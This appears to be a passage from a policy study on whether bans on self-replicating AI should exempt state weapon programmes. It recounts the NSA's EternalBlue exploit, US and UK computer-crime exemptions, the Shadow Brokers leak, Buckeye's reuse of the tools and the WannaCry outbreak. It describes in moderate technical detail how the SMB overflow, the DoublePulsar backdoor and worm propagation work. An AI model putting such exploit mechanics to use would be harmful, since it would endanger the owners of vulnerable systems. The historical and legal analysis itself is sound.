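# The EternalBlue leak and bans that exempt state weapon developers

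## Exploits, worms and the laws that exempt the state

EternalBlue is a program for breaking into computers that run Microsoft Windows. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, built it around a Windows flaw that it had found and did not report. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the program online for anyone to download. Others used it in two worldwide outbreaks that year, WannaCry in May and NotPetya in June. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (Gaudion, 2024) puts the losses in the billions of dollars and notes that investigators traced WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia. As of April 2024 no part of the US government had officially acknowledged making or using EternalBlue. The attribution to the NSA rests on press reports and the findings of companies, including Microsoft.

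A private person who used such a program on somebody else's computer would commit a crime in the United States, Britain and most other countries. An intelligence agency acting with proper authority would not, because the law contains a state exemption, meaning a rule, or an omission from a rule, that lets a government's own agencies and contractors do what others may not. Anyone drafting a ban on self-replicating AI has to decide whether to include such an exemption. A self-replicating AI is a system that can obtain computers and set up working copies of itself on them without a person's help. Each copy needs the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. The question is whether a ban that exempted state programmes would lead to leaks like that of EternalBlue, and whether binding states as well would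 prevent them.

### From flaw to worm

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not permit, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. For example, an office computer might run a small program that shares files with other machines on its network and receives requests containing a file name. If the programmers reserved memory for a name of 200 characters and forgot to check the length of incoming names, a name of 300 characters would spill into the neighbouring memory, where the computer keeps a note of which instruction to run next. The missing check is the vulnerability. An exploit for it would send a name of exactly the right length, with an ending that makes the computer run the sender's instructions.

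As long as the maker of the file-sharing program doesn't know about the missing check, the flaw and any exploit for it are called zero-days. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to prepare a repair. The repair, called a patch, is a new version of the program that checks the length, and it protects only the machines on which somebody installs it. Once a patch is available, specialists call the flaw and its exploit n-days, and attackers can still use them against machines that haven't been updated. EternalBlue was already an n-day when the outbreaks began. Microsoft had issued its patch in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the code and two months before WannaCry.

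A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a person's help. An author can turn the file-name exploit into a worm by adding two routines. One searches the network for other machines running the same program. The other copies the worm onto each machine the exploit has broken into and starts it there, so that the new copy begins its own search. The worm can also carry a payload, which is code for anything else the author wants to do, such as encrypting the victim's files and demanding a ransom.

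Most exploits would make poor worms. An exploit hidden in a document spreads only as fast as people open the document. One that requires physical access to the computer does not spread at all, and one that gives access only to a minor program may be unable to install anything or send anything on. A worm's author therefore looks for an exploit that works over a network, needs no action from the person at the other end and gives full control of the machine. EternalBlue met all three requirements. It used a flaw in Windows's file-sharing service, which mishandled specially crafted messages from other computers and let the sender run code of their choice.

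EternalBlue was an exploit, not a worm. (Gaudion, who writes as a lawyer, uses the name for a whole set of NSA tools, but technical accounts mostly reserve it for the single exploit.) It gave whoever used it access to a computer, but could not spread to the next one on its own. This limits the comparison with AI, because the NSA lost a component that other people, with other aims, built into worms. A self-replicating AI system would already contain the part that spreads.

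### What American law forbids

The main American prohibition is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of the federal criminal code, published on the government's govinfo site in *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It covers spying as well as sabotage. It is an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it, or to knowingly transmit a program or command and thereby intentionally cause damage. The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, which easily covers the effects of a ransomware worm. A first offence of intentionally causing damage carries up to ten years in prison if, for instance, it damages ten or more computers within a year, and up to life if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes death. The Act also applies to computers abroad whose use affects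 American commerce.

Subsection (f) exempts "any lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of an American federal, state or local law-enforcement agency, or of an American intelligence agency. The Justice Department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section describes such activities as "explicitly excluded" in its manual on prosecuting computer crime.

The exemption protects only activity that another law or order has authorised. It mentions neither contractors nor the armed forces, so a contractor would presumably have to show that its work counted as the agency's activity. It covers only American agencies, so a foreign intelligence officer who uses the same exploit on the same computer commits the offence.

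The NSA needed the exemption in subsection (f) to use EternalBlue on other people's machines, but not to build or store it. Section 1030 prohibits breaking into computers, causing damage, extortion, trafficking in passwords and similar acts. It contains no general offence of writing or keeping an exploit, although writing one can be an offence if it forms part of an attempt or conspiracy to commit one of those acts.

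The exemption also limits whom victims can sue for their losses. Subsection (g) lets a victim sue the violator, but an agency that stays within subsection (f) has violated nothing. Subsection (g) also rules out suits over the negligent design of software. If a worm wipes a company's computers, the company can therefore sue the people who released the worm under this section, but not the agency that wrote the exploit or, for negligent design, the software maker. The claim is worth very little when the people who released the worm work for a hostile government.

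### The British pattern and the Budapest Convention

British law is stricter about tools and sets out the state's permission at much greater length. The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* punishes unauthorised access with up to two years in prison, and unauthorised acts that intentionally or recklessly impair a computer with up to ten. In 2015 Parliament added a section on serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. It carries a maximum of fourteen years, or life if the act causes or seriously risks loss of life, illness, injury or grave harm to national security. Section 3A makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years, to make, adapt or supply a program intending it for use in any of these offences.

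On its face, section 3A describes the job of an exploit developer at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. Section 10 protects that developer from prosecution, and Parliament has widened it considerably. In the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* as it stood in February 1991, section 10 preserved only powers of inspection, search or seizure, and only against the basic access offence. The amended *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, in force since May 2015, preserves any enactment "by virtue of which the conduct in question is authorised or required" against every offence from section 1 to section 3A, which covers tool-making. In litigation over the older wording, the government's counsel argued that the gap had never mattered because a later statute on the intelligence services already made authorised hacking lawful.

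That later statute is the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*. Under section 5, a Secretary of State (a senior minister) can issue a warrant that makes interference with property lawful, if the minister thinks the action necessary and is satisfied that it is proportionate. A warrant normally lasts six months, and the minister can renew it. Section 7 is broader. A person who acts abroad under a minister's authorisation has no criminal or civil liability in the United Kingdom, and one authorisation can cover a whole operation or class of acts. Since 2001, section 7 has also covered acts in Britain that target equipment the person believes to be overseas, which is how most hacking of foreign targets works.

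The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* turned part of this permission into a duty. An intelligence service that seeks communications, private information or equipment data must get an equipment interference warrant if it considers that its conduct would otherwise be a computer-misuse offence and if there is a connection with the British Islands, which exists if any of the conduct would take place there. The duty covers only information gathering, so an operation meant purely to disrupt depends on the 1994 powers. Under section 99, what an agency does in accordance with a targeted warrant is "lawful for all purposes". Section 101 allows such a warrant to relate to equipment used to test, maintain or develop hacking capabilities, so ministerial permission can cover development as well as operations.

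The main treaty on the subject is the Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental organisation of European states, opened for signature in Budapest in 2001. The United States and the United Kingdom are both parties. Viruses were part of the reason for the treaty. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* cites their recent spread around the world as proof of how far the consequences of computer crime can reach. Article 6 requires parties to criminalise the production, sale, import and distribution of programs "designed or adapted primarily" for committing the computer offences that the treaty lists. An exploit for breaking into other people's machines seems to be a central example, but the article applies only to conduct that is intentional and "without right", and a government that authorises its own agency under its own law can argue that the agency has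 that right. A state can therefore ratify the convention, prosecute private toolmakers under Article 6 and continue to make exploits itself.

### Three kinds of exemption

Some laws include their own exemptions. The clearest example is subsection (f) of the American statute, which lists the agencies exempt from its prohibition. The exemption is public, and officials don't have to make a new decision under the statute before each operation. It covers only "lawfully authorized" activity, but what counts as such is decided outside the statute, often in secret.

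Other exemptions are granted by authorisation, as in Britain. The law keeps a general prohibition, and a minister lifts it for a particular act or operation. The advantage is a signed document, with conditions and an end date, that an overseer can later ask to see. That advantage shrinks as the permission gets broader, and a section 7 authorisation can be very broad.

The last kind of exemption exists where no rule addresses the conduct. Gaudion finds that a government's decision to keep a vulnerability for its own use is "not expressly prohibited" in either domestic or international law. Governments rely on internal procedures instead. In the United States, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to report a vulnerability to the maker or keep it. The nearest thing to an international rule is a norm, proposed by a United Nations group of experts in 2015,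 that states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities. Such norms are weak, and Gaudion says only that they "arguably" call stockpiling into question.

Section 1030 did not prohibit making or storing exploits, and that omission contributed more to EternalBlue than the exemption in subsection (f) did. The subsection excused the NSA's break-ins, but the Shadow Brokers published an exploit that the agency had made and stored. If Congress had repealed only subsection (f), the agency could still have stockpiled exploits, though it would have had much less reason to. Deleting the state's exemption from a new ban may therefore not be enough. The ban also has to cover development and possession, not just use.

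The exemption applied to the agency, not to the code, so anyone outside the agency who used EternalBlue to break into a computer covered by the Act committed a crime under American law. The prohibition applied in full to the people behind WannaCry and NotPetya, but it did not stop them. If the attributions to North Korea and Russia are right, the attackers had little to fear from an American court. The case against the exemption therefore has to be that it allowed a dangerous tool to exist where others could get hold of it, not that it legalised the outbreaks.

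### How a tool leaves state hands

A leak here means that a state's tool reaches people the state did not intend to have it. An employee or contractor with legitimate access can steal the files. Outsiders can break into the agency's network, or into a server it uses for operations, and take what they find. An insider can also sell a tool to a foreign buyer, or a company that makes exploits for one government can also supply another customer. Public evidence does not show how the Shadow Brokers got EternalBlue.

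A target can also copy a tool used against it. Using an exploit over a network means sending it to the victim's machine, and a victim who records the traffic may capture enough to rebuild it. Security researchers have reported that a Chinese hacking group was using EternalBlue from March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published it, and that the group had probably found the exploit and adapted it.

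Limits on who can open which files make insider theft harder, isolated networks keep intruders out, and criminal penalties and export licences apply to sellers. None of these measures stops a target from copying an exploit used against it. An agency can reduce that risk by using the exploit rarely, or only against people unlikely to notice, but it cannot remove the risk without giving up using the exploit. Agencies will tend to lose exploits in this way to the adversaries they spy on most.

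The agency may also not find out that an exploit has been stolen, because copying a file, unlike stealing a rifle, leaves the original in place. This matters because an agency that knows of the loss can warn the software's maker, who can issue a patch before the new owner does any damage.

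## How the NSA built, kept and lost EternalBlue, to April 2017

The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years before it told Microsoft about the flaw. Someone outside the agency had a copy for part of that time, possibly most of it, and the agency seems not to have known.

### A mistake about length

Windows computers share files and printers over a network using a set of rules called Server Message Block, or SMB. EternalBlue attacked the code that handles an old version, SMB version 1. That code runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, which controls the memory and devices that every other program uses. An attacker who can run their own code there has full control of the machine.

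A message to the file-sharing service can carry a list of extra details about a file, which the service converts from an older format to a newer one. Microsoft's *Analysis of the Shadow Brokers release and mitigation with Windows 10* (2017) traces EternalBlue to how this conversion handles an entry that runs past the end of the message. The service drops the entry and records a shorter length for the list. The length is a 32-bit number, but a faulty instruction rewrites only the lower 16 bits.

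Decimal digits make the effect easier to see. Suppose a list is 10,020 characters long and the service trims it to 9,990. If the service rewrites only the last four digits of the recorded length, the leading 1 stays and the recorded length becomes 19,990. The service still reserves memory for 9,990 characters but copies in 19,990, so the extra 10,000, which the sender chooses, overwrite whatever comes next in the kernel's memory.

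Random damage to kernel memory usually crashes the computer, so EternalBlue had to control where the data landed. *EternalBlue*, a study for the security company Check Point (Grossman, 2017), describes two more bugs that the exploit used. One let the attacker begin a message as one type and finish it as another, and so deliver a list long enough to trigger the mistake. The other let the attacker reserve a space of the right size in advance, so that the spill overwrote part of Windows's record of another network connection. Windows then stored the next message on that connection at an address the attacker had picked, and ran the code in it.

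On versions before Windows 8 the attacker didn't need a password, because those versions accepted anonymous connections by default. But organisations normally block SMB at the boundary between their own networks and the internet, so EternalBlue was most useful to someone who already controlled a machine inside the network or who found one that was exposed to the internet. The exploit also depended on a region of memory from which Windows 7 would run code but newer versions would not.

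### DoublePulsar and the rest of the kit

EternalBlue delivered DoublePulsar, a backdoor, which is a hidden way back into a computer that an attacker has already broken into. *UPSynergy*, another Check Point study (Lechtik and Grossman, 2019), reports that DoublePulsar attaches itself to the part of the file-sharing service that handles invalid messages and checks those messages for one of three commands. One command makes the computer accept further code and run it in the kernel. Without the backdoor, an operator would have had to run the exploit again for every new task, and each attempt could crash the target.

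The DoublePulsar backdoor stayed in memory and did not install itself on the disk, which left less for an investigator to find. This was inconvenient for a spy, because the backdoor did not survive a restart unless the attacker added something more permanent. Microsoft reported this about copies installed by EternalRomance, a related exploit.

The NSA kept its exploits separate from the programs they delivered. Its operators used a control program, FuzzBunch, to enter a target's address and launch a suitable exploit. Grossman compares FuzzBunch to Metasploit, a publicly available toolkit that security testers use. The files also contained text describing what each component was for. This let the agency's staff use an exploit without understanding it, and it was just as helpful to anyone who later downloaded the kit. The Shadow Brokers published the finished exploit and the software for running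 it, rather than a description of a flaw that a skilled programmer might have turned into an exploit after weeks of work.

### Five years of use

Most public information about the NSA's use of EternalBlue comes from former employees and officials who spoke to the Washington Post in May 2017, days after WannaCry. The Daily Herald also ran the article, under the title *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. The former employees who described the exploit spoke anonymously, and the agency did not comment. Some of the officials wanted to defend the NSA, but much of what the former employees said was unflattering to it.

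One former NSA employee called the intelligence that EternalBlue brought in "unreal", and another compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". At first the exploit crashed so many targets that staff nicknamed it EternalBlueScreen, after the blue screen that Windows shows when it crashes. The agency responded by requiring a senior supervisor to approve each target. Its programmers made the exploit more stable over the next few years.

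Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should reveal it to Microsoft. The agency kept using it. The difficulty was that the exploit was valuable and dangerous for the same reason, namely that so many computers ran the vulnerable software. Samir Jain, a former White House cyber official, told the paper that such flaws may open up more targets, and that the breadth of the possible harm should weigh heavily in the decision. (The government's formal procedure for making these decisions changed in 2014, and its history belongs with the wider dispute over secret flaws.)

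The officials knew fairly precisely what could go wrong. If a target noticed the exploit and turned it against the United States, one former employee said, "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable", since an attacker would need only a foothold inside the network. This danger decreased while the NSA was using EternalBlue, because the American military and many other institutions updated their most vulnerable software. Critics asked what would have happened if the Shadow Brokers had published the exploit in 2014, before the government began those upgrades.

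Requiring a supervisor's approval limited how often the agency used EternalBlue, but not how many people could copy it. The exploit belonged to a hacking unit called Tailored Access Operations (TAO), which had grown from a side project into a unit with an office park in Maryland and teams in four other states. The New York Times investigated the unit's losses in a November 2017 article, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran as *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*. By then hundreds of people were potential leakers. TAO at first kept its most sensitive material in safes, but their weight threatened the building, so the agency allowed locked filing cabinets instead.

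Edward Snowden, a contractor, had already taken hundreds of thousands of documents from the NSA in 2013. The agency then tightened its rules and spent millions of dollars on technology to catch insiders. Employees told the New York Times that the problem could not be solved at an agency where thousands of people passed through the gates and a storage device could fit on a key ring.

### An auction without a buyer

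On 13 August 2016 a new Twitter account in the name of the Shadow Brokers announced an auction of hacking tools. The group said it had taken them from the Equation Group, the Russian security company Kaspersky's name for the NSA's hackers. It posted a free sample, and NSA staff saw at once that the files were real. The sample contained exploits for firewalls (devices that filter traffic between a network and the internet) from Cisco, Juniper, Fortinet and other makers, as SecurityWeek later recounted, but it did not contain EternalBlue.

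By 31 October, the auction had raised just over two bitcoins, about $1,400, from 69 bids, according to Fortune (2016). Security researchers treated it as a joke, partly because bitcoin payments are easy to trace. The group cancelled the auction, declaring "No winners", as International Business Times UK's *Shadow Brokers cancel auction of alleged stolen NSA cyberweapons* reported. It offered instead to publish the password to the remaining files once the public had paid in 10,000 bitcoins, about $7 million at the October exchange rate. When the public did not pay, the group offered to sell the tools directly for a total of 1,000 bitcoins, or around $800,000.

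In January 2017 the group announced that it was giving up, saying its work was too risky and brought in too little money. That month it also published a list of the tools it held, which included Windows exploits. On 8 April it returned with an open letter to President Trump and the password to the files it had locked the previous year. On 14 April it released the Windows collection for free, including EternalBlue, DoublePulsar and FuzzBunch. VICE's *Follow the Bitcoin From the Shadow Brokers NSA Hacking Tool Auction* found that almost a year after the auction opened, the group's bitcoin address had received 10.5 bitcoins, worth roughly $24,000.

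The Shadow Brokers held the Windows tools back for eight months, apparently because they hoped to sell them. That delay, which the NSA could not control, gave Microsoft time to fix the flaw before the exploit became public. If the group had released EternalBlue as its free sample in August 2016, instead of firewall exploits, anyone could have used it against any vulnerable Windows computer before Microsoft had a patch.

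### The warning and the patch

According to the Daily Herald version of the Post's article, the NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, but the article does not date the warning. A former senior official said that the first release, in August 2016, had set off a "robust discussion" in the Obama administration. By then the exploits had lost much of their intelligence value, and officials decided that the NSA would alert any affected companies. This suggests that they decided to tell Microsoft that summer, although the official may have meant only the companies affected by the August release, which were firewall makers.

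Other evidence points to the following winter. Schneier on Security's *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools* (2017) puts the warning in early 2017, which would fit a response to the January list. *The Shadow Brokers Vulnerability Equities Process* (2017), posted on the national-security blog emptywheel on the day of the April release, argued that the agency had had at least 96 days to warn Microsoft. Ninety-six days before 14 April was 8 January. The post quotes Microsoft as saying at first only that it was reviewing the report, and later that, apart from reporters, "no individual or organization has contacted us" about the released materials. After Microsoft announced that it had already fixed most of the flaws, emptywheel added that this suggested the NSA had warned the company after all. Microsoft's denial may still have been accurate, because a private warning in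 January or February would have come before the Windows materials were released.

Microsoft normally issues its patches on the second Tuesday of each month, but in February 2017 it missed the date. Microsoft's *February 2017 security update release* (2017) blamed "a last minute issue that could impact some customers", and a day later the company postponed all the patches to 14 March. The March patches included the one for EternalBlue, but no public evidence shows that Microsoft delayed the batch to finish it. ITPro Today's *Microsoft Delays February Patch Tuesday Updates Until Next Month* (2017) relays the only explanation that reporters obtained at the time, a ZDNet journalist's report that the system for assembling the updates may have failed. It is also possible that the EternalBlue patch was ready in February and that the delay left users without its protection for an extra month.

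Microsoft released the patch on 14 March in security bulletin MS17-010. According to Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), the worst of the flaws could let an attacker run code by sending specially crafted messages to an SMB version 1 server. Microsoft usually thanks whoever reports a flaw, but its long list of acknowledgements for March named nobody for MS17-010. In Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017), a spokesperson said the company might leave out a name for several reasons, such as when an employee reports the flaw or the person reporting it asks not to be credited. An intelligence agency would presumably ask not to be credited, but the missing name does not prove that one did.

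Customers therefore had one month to install the patch before the exploit was published, with no public indication that this patch mattered more than most. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, thought the government had handled the disclosure itself correctly, but complained that no senior official had then said publicly that the flaw was very serious. But a prominent warning would also have shown attackers which of the month's patches to study and come close to confirming that the tool was the NSA's.

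Microsoft reviewed the Shadow Brokers' collection on 14 April, the day it was published. *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (Microsoft, 2017) covers twelve exploits. Microsoft had already patched the flaws used by nine of them, and the other three did not work on any supported version of Windows. The MS17-010 update blocked four of the nine, EternalBlue, EternalChampion, EternalRomance and EternalSynergy. Several of the other five relied on flaws that Microsoft had fixed years before, in one case in 2008.

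Anyone who had not updated, or could not, was still vulnerable. A US government alert, CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017), warned that the tools might be a critical threat and that software Microsoft no longer supported was at particular risk. Within two weeks, and before WannaCry began, attackers had used tools from the release to infect more than 200,000 computers.

### How the files got out

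The investigators could at least see roughly what they had lost. None of the published files date from after 2013. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser article describes three complete "ops disks", TAO's term for its tool kits, along with unrelated material. This included a manual for an old hacking system, some PowerPoint presentations and files from an operation against Swift, the network banks use for payment messages. The assorted files seem to have come from different times.

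Schneier on Security puts the theft in 2012 or 2013, based on the dates of the files and their limited support for Windows 8. If that is right, the NSA kept using EternalBlue for at least three years after losing it. But the dates only show how old the files are, and a thief could have copied them in 2015 from a disk that nobody had updated since 2013.

An insider is the simplest explanation for the leak of complete tool kits, since an employee could have copied them to a storage device and walked out. The Shadow Brokers' reply to Jake Williams, a former TAO hacker, is another reason to suspect one. After he wrote about the group on his company's blog, they named him as a former member of the unit, which he had never disclosed, and mentioned technical details of secret operations he had carried out. He concluded that the writer was either a well-placed insider or someone who had stolen a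 great deal of operational data. The group's posts, in deliberately broken English, also showed that they knew American politics well. The agency suspended staff and gave them lie-detector tests, but the New York Times reported in November 2017, fifteen months into the investigation, that officials still did not know whether they were looking for an insider, a hacker or both.

In 2016 FBI agents arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had worked with TAO, after finding his house, car and garden shed full of classified material that he had taken over many years. It included much of what the Shadow Brokers had. Officials told the New York Times that they did not believe he had deliberately supplied it, though they had looked into whether thieves or hackers had targeted him. Martin pleaded guilty in 2019 to retaining national defence information and received a nine-year prison sentence.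 The Shadow Brokers went on posting messages signed with their cryptographic key while he was in custody, so somebody else must have been able to use the key, but he may still have been the source of the files without knowing it.

In another case, a TAO software developer took hacking tools home, and Russian hackers stole them from his computer. Reporters later identified him as Nghia Pho, who pleaded guilty in December 2017 to wilfully retaining national defence information. EternalBlue could plausibly have leaked the same way, but the case does not show that the stolen files were the ones the Shadow Brokers published. For Pho to have been the group's only source, he would also have had to take home the Swift files and the presentations. Neither Martin nor Pho was convicted of giving anything to the Shadow Brokers.

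The remaining theories don't depend on an employee having taken anything home. NSA hackers work through computers outside the agency, and one hacker might have left tools on such a computer, where an outsider found them. That could explain how a set of exploits leaked, but the leak also included PowerPoint presentations, which an operator would have had no reason to load onto a server used for break-ins. The New York Times therefore considered this theory unlikely. Alternatively, outsiders might have broken into the NSA's own network. Some officials doubted that anyone could have obtained the whole collection this way, but some TAO hackers thought a skilled and patient attacker might have managed it. One pointed out that "we've done it to other countries".

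American officials strongly believed, on circumstantial evidence, that Russia was behind the Shadow Brokers. The slow release of stolen files resembled the release of Democratic Party emails in 2016, which American intelligence attributed to Russia. Russian spies also had a motive, because American security companies had been exposing their hacking groups since 2014. The free release of tools that the group had failed to sell would also fit a government's aims better than a criminal's. American prosecutors have charged nobody with the theft or the publication. David Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist, said in 2019 that he did not know whether anyone but the Russians knew what had happened, and that even Russian involvement was uncertain.

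An agency that does not know how it lost its tools cannot be sure that it has fixed the cause. In November 2017 the NSA was still replacing much of its collection of tools and worried that a leaker might remain on its staff. The CIA was trying to find out how it had lost the Vault 7 files, and investigators questioned people who had worked for both agencies in case one person was responsible for both losses.

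### Buckeye and the exploit it actually used

One NSA employee feared that a target might notice EternalBlue and use it against the United States, and something very similar happened with another exploit from the same family. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group it calls Buckeye had been using NSA tools since March 2016. Other researchers have linked the group, also known as APT3, to China's Ministry of State Security.

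According to Symantec's *Buckeye*, the group used a variant of DoublePulsar, which it installed with its own exploit tool, Bemstour. Bemstour relied on two Windows flaws. The NSA's EternalRomance and EternalSynergy also exploited the first, listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2017-0143. The second, CVE-2019-0703, leaked information about the target's memory, and none of the published NSA tools used it. Several accounts, including encyclopedia entries, state that Buckeye used EternalBlue, but Symantec's report does not, and EternalBlue's flaw has a different number, CVE-2017-0144. Microsoft lists EternalRomance under a third number, CVE-2017-0145, but no technical account connects Buckeye with EternalBlue's flaw. The confusion probably arose because MS17-010 fixed all three 2017 flaws and the exploits have similar names.

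The flaws also differ. EternalBlue depended on a miscalculated length. In the flaw that Buckeye used, the file-sharing service processed one type of message as another, moved its marker for where to write incoming data, and so wrote later data outside the space it had reserved.

Symantec's earliest evidence of Buckeye using Bemstour is an attack on a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016. An hour later Buckeye used it against an educational institution in Belgium. An improved version, which also worked on 64-bit computers and newer versions of Windows, appeared that September in an attack on an educational institution in Hong Kong. In 2017 attackers used the tool in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam. Symantec thought the attackers probably wanted to steal information. The attacks hit a few selected targets and did far less damage than the 2017 outbreaks.

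Buckeye is very unlikely to have got its tools from the same files as the Shadow Brokers. Its version of DoublePulsar contained code for Windows 8.1 and appears to be newer than the published one. The group also never used FuzzBunch, which it would presumably have had if it had obtained one of TAO's complete kits. Symantec considered whether Buckeye had rebuilt the tools from network traffic it recorded during an NSA attack, taken them from a poorly secured NSA server, or received them from an NSA insider. Its report says the technical evidence gives less support to the last two explanations. Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers* carried a more definite press statement, in which Symantec called this the first case it had seen of a group recovering unknown tools from an attack and using them against others.

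Lechtik and Grossman then examined Bemstour in detail and found good evidence that it was built from recorded network traffic. Messages between Windows computers contain identifiers that normally change with each connection. Many of these were fixed in Bemstour, as if its programmers had copied them from a recorded session, and the tool also contained fragments of other messages that it never used. Buckeye had found a new Windows flaw to make its exploit work on newer versions, which a group with the NSA's original tools would not have needed to do, because EternalSynergy already worked on those versions. Lechtik and Grossman think the recording most likely came from a Chinese computer that the NSA attacked while Buckeye was monitoring it. DoublePulsar was easier to obtain, since the attacker has to send the backdoor to the target. Buckeye seems to have reused its code unchanged inside a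 layer of encryption.

The reconstruction is inferred from the code, and nobody has published the recorded traffic. If it is right, the NSA lost this exploit by using it, and requiring a supervisor to approve each target could have reduced the risk only a little. The employee's warning shows that people inside the agency understood the risk while EternalBlue was still in use.

In March 2017, a year after the first known attack, Microsoft patched the flaw that both Buckeye and the NSA had used. Symantec reported the second flaw to Microsoft in September 2018, and Microsoft patched it on 12 March 2019. Buckeye had apparently stopped operating in mid-2017, and American prosecutors indicted three alleged members that November, but somebody continued to develop Bemstour. The most recent copy that Symantec found dates from 23 March 2019, eleven days after the second patch.

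## WannaCry and NotPetya, May and June 2017

WannaCry began on 12 May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw that EternalBlue exploits and 28 days after the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the patch and 74 days after publication. An organisation that had installed the March patch on every machine was safe from WannaCry but could still lose its network to NotPetya, which also spread with stolen passwords. The leak therefore explains WannaCry better than it explains NotPetya.

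### How WannaCry spread

Most ransomware arrives by email and runs only when somebody opens it. Microsoft called WannaCry a "unique case" because it did not need anyone to open anything. It began spreading at about 8 a.m. UTC on a Friday, probably from a computer whose file-sharing service was exposed to the internet.

Each copy of the worm first tried to contact a web address of random-looking letters. If it got an answer, it shut down. Otherwise, it encrypted the victim's files, deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps, and demanded $300 in bitcoin, rising to $600 after three days. It also searched the local network and random internet addresses for computers that accepted connections on port 445, which Windows file sharing uses. When it found a vulnerable machine, it broke in with EternalBlue and used DoublePulsar, the NSA's backdoor, to install and start a new copy. If somebody else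 had already left DoublePulsar on the machine, the worm used that backdoor instead of breaking in with EternalBlue.

The security company Rapid7 (2017) runs decoy computers that record attacks. Between 12 and 14 May, most of the traffic reaching them on port 445 consisted of attempts to exploit the flaw that WannaCry used. A worm that picks addresses at random is as likely to reach a decoy with nothing worth ransoming as it is to reach a hospital.

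### The kill switch

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who blogs as MalwareTech, stopped the worm that afternoon without realising it. He writes in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017) that he came back from lunch to find reports of health-service computers failing all over Britain. He ran a copy of the worm on a test machine, saw it try to contact an unregistered address, and registered the address. Criminals often control infected computers through such addresses, and he had registered several thousand of them in the previous year. The infected machines would then contact his own server, called a sinkhole, which let him count them and warn their owners.

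An employee who read the worm's code told Hutchins that the registration had set off the encryption. Then a researcher at another company, Darien Huss of Proofpoint, posted that it had stopped the encryption. Hutchins ran the worm again and nothing happened. When he stopped his test machine from reaching the address, the worm encrypted the machine's files.

The address became known as a kill switch, on the theory that WannaCry's creators wanted a way to stop the worm if something went wrong. Hutchins thinks it was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often run malicious programs in closed test environments, some of which answer every request the program sends. A program can detect such an environment by contacting an address that doesn't exist, and quit if it gets an answer. But WannaCry always checked the same address, so once Hutchins had registered it, every copy that could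 reach it quit as if it were in a test environment.

The registration did not restore any files, and it stopped only the version that contained that address. Two variants with different addresses soon appeared. Matt Suiche, another security researcher, registered the first address on 14 May, and Check Point registered the other a day later. Infected machines were contacting Check Point's address about once a second, according to Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017). Another version did not check for an address. Attackers also tried to knock Hutchins's server offline with floods of traffic, which would have let the original worm resume. Installing the patch was a more lasting remedy. The day after the outbreak began, Microsoft released it for Windows XP and other systems that it no longer supported. It had prepared those patches in February, but only for customers who paid for extended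 support.

### Counting the infected machines

WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public-spending watchdog. The 200,000 figure was already in wide use within days of the outbreak. Kryptos Logic, the company that ran the sinkhole, presumes in *WannaCry* (2017) that the figure came from its own data and calls it conservative. Another common figure is 300,000 computers in 150 countries. DW's *'Highly likely' North Korea link to WannaCry*, for example, gives this figure without explaining who counted the computers or how.

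The sinkhole recorded internet addresses, which do not correspond exactly to computers. Hundreds of office machines may share one address, while a single laptop may use several in a week. Kryptos Logic recorded about 727,000 addresses in two weeks, according to Graham Cluley's *Windows XP ‘did not contribute much’ to WannaCry infection totals*. Hutchins warned in *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy* (MalwareTech, 2017) that his live count had become less accurate because members of the public were clicking on links to the kill-switch domain, although the company filtered out such visits before notifying victims.

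The sinkhole also started counting only when the worm stopped encrypting files, so its data mostly cover machines that WannaCry reached without harming. Kryptos Logic estimated that the worm disrupted a few hundred thousand systems before the registration and reached another two or three million afterwards, and that without the kill switch the total could have reached tens of millions. That last number is a projection by the company whose researcher registered the address, but even on the lower estimates, the kill switch seems to have prevented most of the possible damage.

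### The National Health Service

The effects on the health service in England are unusually well documented. The National Audit Office found that WannaCry affected at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 trusts out of their devices. The other 46 reported disruption without reporting an infection, for example because they had shut down their email as a precaution or shared records with an infected trust. The worm also infected 595 GP practices and eight other organisations. (Articles from October 2017, such as HuffPost's *NHS Cyber 'Wannacry' Attack Could Have Been Avoided With 'Basic' Security*, give the watchdog's original count of 81 trusts, which it later revised.)

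NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments, including operations, between 12 and 18 May. That count left out follow-up outpatient appointments, so NHS England used the normal ratio of follow-up to first appointments to estimate a total of 19,494. Nobody counted cancelled GP appointments. At least 139 patients had urgent referrals for possible cancer cancelled, and five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients, but they relied on their ordinary reporting channels and did not look for delayed effects. The National Audit Office could not find out what the disruption had cost. The Department of Health later estimated £92 million, most of it for restoring computer systems after the outbreak.

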